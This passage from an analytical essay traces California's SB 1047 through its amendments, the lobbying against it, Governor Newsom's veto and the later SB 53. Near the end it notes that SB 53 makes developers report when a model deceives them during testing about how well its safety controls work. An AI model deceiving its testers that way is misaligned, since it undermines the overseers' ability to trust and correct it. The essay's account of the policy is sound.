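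The critics' best reply was about the certificate executives had to swear to, which covered "the nature and magnitude" of harms that a model might reasonably cause. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that even leading researchers don't know what those harms are. Andreessen Horowitz expected lawyers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. These objections explain why an honest executive might hesitate to sign, though neither shows that one would have been convicted. In August legislators replaced perjury with the ordinary civil penalties for lying to the state.

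The amendments also made official guidance less binding. The April version of the bill would have required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included any relevant guidance from the Frontier Model Division as well as industry best practice. An agency that did not yet exist could therefore have written binding rules for companies. The final text required developers only to "consider" such guidance. This change addressed a reasonable complaint, although the bill had never given the Division the police powers that the Alliance for the Future said it would have.

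The remaining objection was that "reasonable" is vague. Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer who spoke after Wiener at Y Combinator in July, said he would have a hard time knowing what to do to comply. The final text improved on the version he was discussing, but it still left much to a court's judgment. Mowshowitz answered that the alternatives are worse. The state could dictate every test or hold developers liable for any harm, however careful they had been, and few of the bill's opponents would have preferred either.

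This uncertainty mostly affected large developers such as Meta rather than startups. A company could quickly work out whether the bill covered it from how much computing power it used and how much it spent on it. Verdon's prediction of paralysis among small startups is therefore hard to reconcile with the final text, unless he meant that founders would go on believing what they had heard about the April draft.

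### Three companies under both texts

The table applies the April and final texts to three invented companies, using the July 2024 price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations.

| Company | April 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Startup training a $20 million model | Covered if it could match a 2024 model trained on 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| Startup spending $2 million to fine-tune an open model | No safety duties of its own, but possibly restrictions from the original developer | Not covered |
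| Company releasing the weights of a $200 million model | Covered, and answerable for derivatives without limit | Covered, and answerable until a fine-tuner passes both thresholds |

The $20 million model uses about 2 × 10^25 operations, so probably neither text would have covered it in 2024. A few years later, better methods might have let a model at that price match the best models of 2024. The April text would then have covered it, but the text as amended in June would not. Under the April text, the startup could have claimed the exemption fairly easily if its model was weaker on every relevant benchmark than a model that was plainly harmless or already exempt. Otherwise it would have needed a safety protocol, protection against sophisticated hackers and an annual certificate signed under penalty of perjury.

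A startup spending $2 million on fine-tuning had little to fear from either version of the bill. As Mowshowitz explained in the spring, the original developer was responsible for safety. That developer had to place "reasonable requirements" on people who built on its model, so the law might have affected the startup through licence terms. The startup's main risk was what the original developer, which had spent $200 million, would decide to do.

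That company's compliance costs would have been modest. Mowshowitz cites a thinly traded prediction market that put the chance of getting the yearly audit for under $500,000 at 81 percent. That amount is 0.25 percent of the training bill. The civil penalty for a first violation that did harm could have reached $20 million, plus damages.

The company's decision to release the model's weights would have depended on its tests. If they showed that the model could do little to help anyone cause a critical harm, the company could have released the weights under either version of the bill. If they showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and that only its trained refusals prevented this, the final version would almost certainly have forbidden the release, because releasing the weights would have released that ability too. The decision would have been hardest if the tests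 were inconclusive, because the company would have had to guess what a court would call reasonable in an area of law that Wiener himself described as new and unsettled.

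## The wider opposition and Governor Newsom's veto

Verdon and the Alliance for the Future belonged to a much larger opposition, many of whose members had more money or better access to the governor. The opponents made many of the same arguments but had different ways to pressure him.

### What each opponent could bring to bear

Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, ran the loudest campaign. Its partners attacked the bill in open letters, newspaper articles and interviews. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, predicted in a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* that most startups would have to leave for friendlier states or countries. The firm also hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Governor Newsom's, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

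The firm presented itself as the defender of "little tech". Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that it had also invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board.

More than 130 founders signed Y Combinator's letter, which warned that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. In July, Y Combinator hosted the event where founders questioned Wiener.

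The largest AI companies had lobbyists and employed many Californians. Google told legislators that the bill would make the state one of the world's worst places to develop AI, and Meta argued that it would discourage the release of open models such as Llama. The two companies spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), though that sum also covered dozens of other policies. OpenAI took no public position until August, when, according to Lovely, it told Wiener that serious AI risks were national security matters for the federal government.

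Midha and several signatories of the September letter called the bill "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use it to shut out small ones. Astral Codex Ten pointed out after the veto that three of the biggest companies had opposed the bill. It was evidently not their plan, although a rule can still favour large companies that dislike it, because they can better afford the cost of complying.

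Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng gave the opposition scientific authority. Ng wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and his post about the bill drew more than a million views on X, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Li's article in Fortune probably had more political influence, because members of Congress cited it. They didn't mention that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her startup. The investment was relevant, though it doesn't make her argument wrong.

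Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor whose name heads the September letter, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers later took the lead in open models, but SB 1047 can't have been the cause, because it never became law.

Some critics in the open-source community wanted a different kind of regulation. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought California could lead in regulating AI but objected to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a site where people share open models, said he shared the bill's aim of making developers accountable, but he thought its drafters had overlooked models that public bodies, charities and groups of researchers train together (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047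 sparks fierce debate*).

Democrats in Congress made it easier for Newsom to reject a bill from his own party. Eight House Democrats from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to him on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They also complained that the bill focused on hypothetical extremes and largely ignored present problems such as deepfakes. Lofgren also lobbied state legislators, with little success. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House and an ally of Newsom's, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed.

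According to Transformer, the veteran technology investor Ron Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill. He had supported both Newsom and Wiener in the past. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway rallied the technology industry behind him and gave $200,000, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The bill had prominent supporters and polled well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed it, as did Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also endorsed it and valued the bill's protection for whistleblowers. When pollsters worked with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, to write a neutral question about it, 62 percent of Californians were in favour and 25 percent against. Mowshowitz reported this result in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* but accepted that most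 voters hadn't thought much about the subject.

### Where effective accelerationism fits

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in a CalMatters guest commentary, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, that some of the "most vehement opposition" came from effective accelerationists. The commentary did not name Verdon or describe anything his movement had done against the bill.

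Gandhi also accused them of listing sustainability, social responsibility and ethics as enemies. That sounds more like Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 than the *Notes* by Jezos and bayeslord. Confusing the two would be understandable, since the manifesto lists Beff Jezos among its "patron saints".

The *Open Letter* of September, which Verdon signed, is another link between him and Andreessen's firm. The firm had published its own open letter against SB 1047 in late June, and the September letter repeats 26 consecutive words of a sentence that Goldman quotes from it, including the warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect". The sentences differ only at the end, where the firm praised the entrepreneurship that makes California "what it is today" and the September letter has "a leader" instead.

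The September letter shares the same 26 words with Andreessen Horowitz's published text, so either the firm's staff helped to draft the letter or its organisers copied the text. Three people from the firm and its cryptocurrency arm signed the letter, though well down the list, at numbers 137, 183 and 196. Verdon endorsed an argument in the firm's words, but his signature doesn't show that he worked with the firm or knew where the words came from.

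Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had received most of the attention on Twitter but perhaps did not have the most political clout. These supporters had just lost, and may have preferred to blame donors rather than admit that public arguments had worked. But if they were right about Andreessen Horowitz, a rich firm with a well-connected lobbyist, Verdon probably had even less influence on the governor.

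### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom had hinted at his doubts for months. In May he warned that California could put itself in a "perilous position" by over-regulating AI. On 17 September, on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, he worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as Fortune (2024) reported. The veto letter, which its organisers had last updated the day before, also contains the phrase "chilling effect". But the phrase is common, and Andreessen Horowitz had used it in June, so this doesn't show that Newsom had read the letter.

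In his veto message twelve days later, Newsom objected first that the bill used training cost and computing power to decide which models to cover. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out "equally or even more dangerous", so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The message did not mention open source or startups.

Newsom had a point, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. But the $100 million minimum he criticized was the bill's main concession to small companies.

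He also complained that the bill would have held a company to the same "stringent standards" whether people used its model to answer customers' questions or to help make critical decisions. Mowshowitz replied that the bill dealt with whether a model was safe to release and placed no restrictions on particular functions afterwards. Astral Codex Ten asked how rules for users would stop terrorists who had fine-tuned an open model, since they would be unlikely to obey California's regulations. That is a strong reply for the harms SB 1047 listed, but rules about use make more sense for problems such as biased hiring software, which the bill did not address.

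Newsom also wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but he didn't explain what such an analysis would have to show. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest the bill had no empirical basis. He added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while legislators could still change the bill.

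Verdon got the veto he had asked for, but much of Newsom's reasoning conflicted with the ideas of Verdon's movement. Newsom shared the worry about innovation and mentioned it briefly. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that safety protocols were necessary, and that California might have to act without Congress. He objected that the bill left small models alone, although Verdon had feared that it would paralyse small startups. By the reasoning of the *Notes*, a law that also covered smaller models would do more harm than one limited to the largest.

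Other signatories of the September letter held views closer to the governor's. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, urged him to "regulate use cases", and several others made the same request.

### Competing explanations

Many people doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons. Mowshowitz looked for anyone who believed them and found only Ball, who accepted some of them. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had just objected to the bill's exemption for smaller models.

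Newsom's objection to regulating AI by size is the hardest of his reasons to believe, because in 2025 he signed a law that also targeted the largest developers. His preference for regulating particular uses looks more sincere. According to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call, he signed 17 other AI bills in the same season as the veto, several of them about specific problems such as deepfakes.

The simplest explanation for the veto is that Newsom thought SB 1047 would damage an industry California depends on. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) notes how much the state's budget rises and falls with the incomes of wealthy technology workers and investors. Newsom told Benioff that California dominated AI and that he didn't want to lose its competitive edge. He had made a similar argument when rejecting limits on driverless trucks. This explanation fits what he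 had been saying since May. If it is right, he spent only a few words of his official message on his strongest reason.

Others blame the veto on donors and ambition. Besides Conway, the Los Angeles Times names several technology executives and investors who each gave more than $100,000 to fight the recall. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that anyone considering a run for president would be frightened of angering such donors. Newsom said the decision on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

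That remark suggests that access mattered, and Conway had plenty of it. But nobody has shown that a donor changed Newsom's mind, and the same donors were making the economic argument, so the effect of their access is hard to separate from the effect of the argument. Newsom also defied the industry that year by signing a bill limiting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta and Google.

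Politico reported that many people saw Pelosi's opposition as an attempt to weaken Wiener, who might compete with her daughter to succeed her in Congress. Pelosi denied this, telling KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Even if weakening Wiener was her motive, that wouldn't explain Newsom's veto.

The September letter is the only known link between the veto and Verdon or the Alliance for the Future. Newsom's veto message named no opponents. Politico and the Los Angeles Times described the lobbying at length but mentioned neither Verdon nor the Alliance.

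Verdon may have had an indirect influence by making faster AI development a cause that powerful people were proud to support. After the veto, Andreessen thanked Newsom on X for choosing "freedom to compute" over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", wording very similar to that of Jezos's posts. But Andreessen also had investments to protect and had championed technology long before e/acc existed, so it is impossible to say how much the movement influenced him.

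### After the veto

The stock market barely reacted to the veto. Astral Codex Ten found that shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average on the next trading day, the same as the NASDAQ index. The veto had not been certain, since prediction markets gave the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law the day before. The small reaction counts against the claim that SB 1047 would have devastated the industry, though the share prices of four very large companies are weak evidence of how the bill would have affected small startups.

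On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, would help develop new safeguards. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said it was ironic to give the job to outspoken opponents and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li replied that it would be ironic to leave out the experts.

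Olle turned out to be too pessimistic. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". It also found that evidence of AI helping novices towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown since its draft in March. Senator Scott Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, described in his office's *What They Are Saying*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

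| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish their safety protocols | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting serious safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audits | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
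| New liability for harm a model causes | Yes | No |

SB 53 also added a duty for developers to tell the state when a model deceives them during testing about how well its safety controls work, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

The new law, SB 53, avoided the main disputes of 2024. It required companies to disclose their precautions, but it did not have courts decide whether releasing a model had been reasonable or hold developers liable for what others did with their open models. The major AI companies did not publicly oppose it, and Anthropic backed it, according to Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025). It is unclear whether Verdon took a position. SB 53 largely removed the legal ambiguity he had complained about, but it was still the kind of top-down rule that the *Notes* argue against.

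In December 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that he no longer wanted to drive the conversation about AI regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). But the following August the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Conway also backed the group.

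Lofgren had welcomed the veto partly because she wanted the federal government to handle the issue, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried instead to stop states from regulating AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). A later attempt to put a similar measure in the annual defence bill also failed, and The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, promising to "look for other places" for it.

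President Trump then tried a different route, directing the Justice Department in a December 2025 executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.
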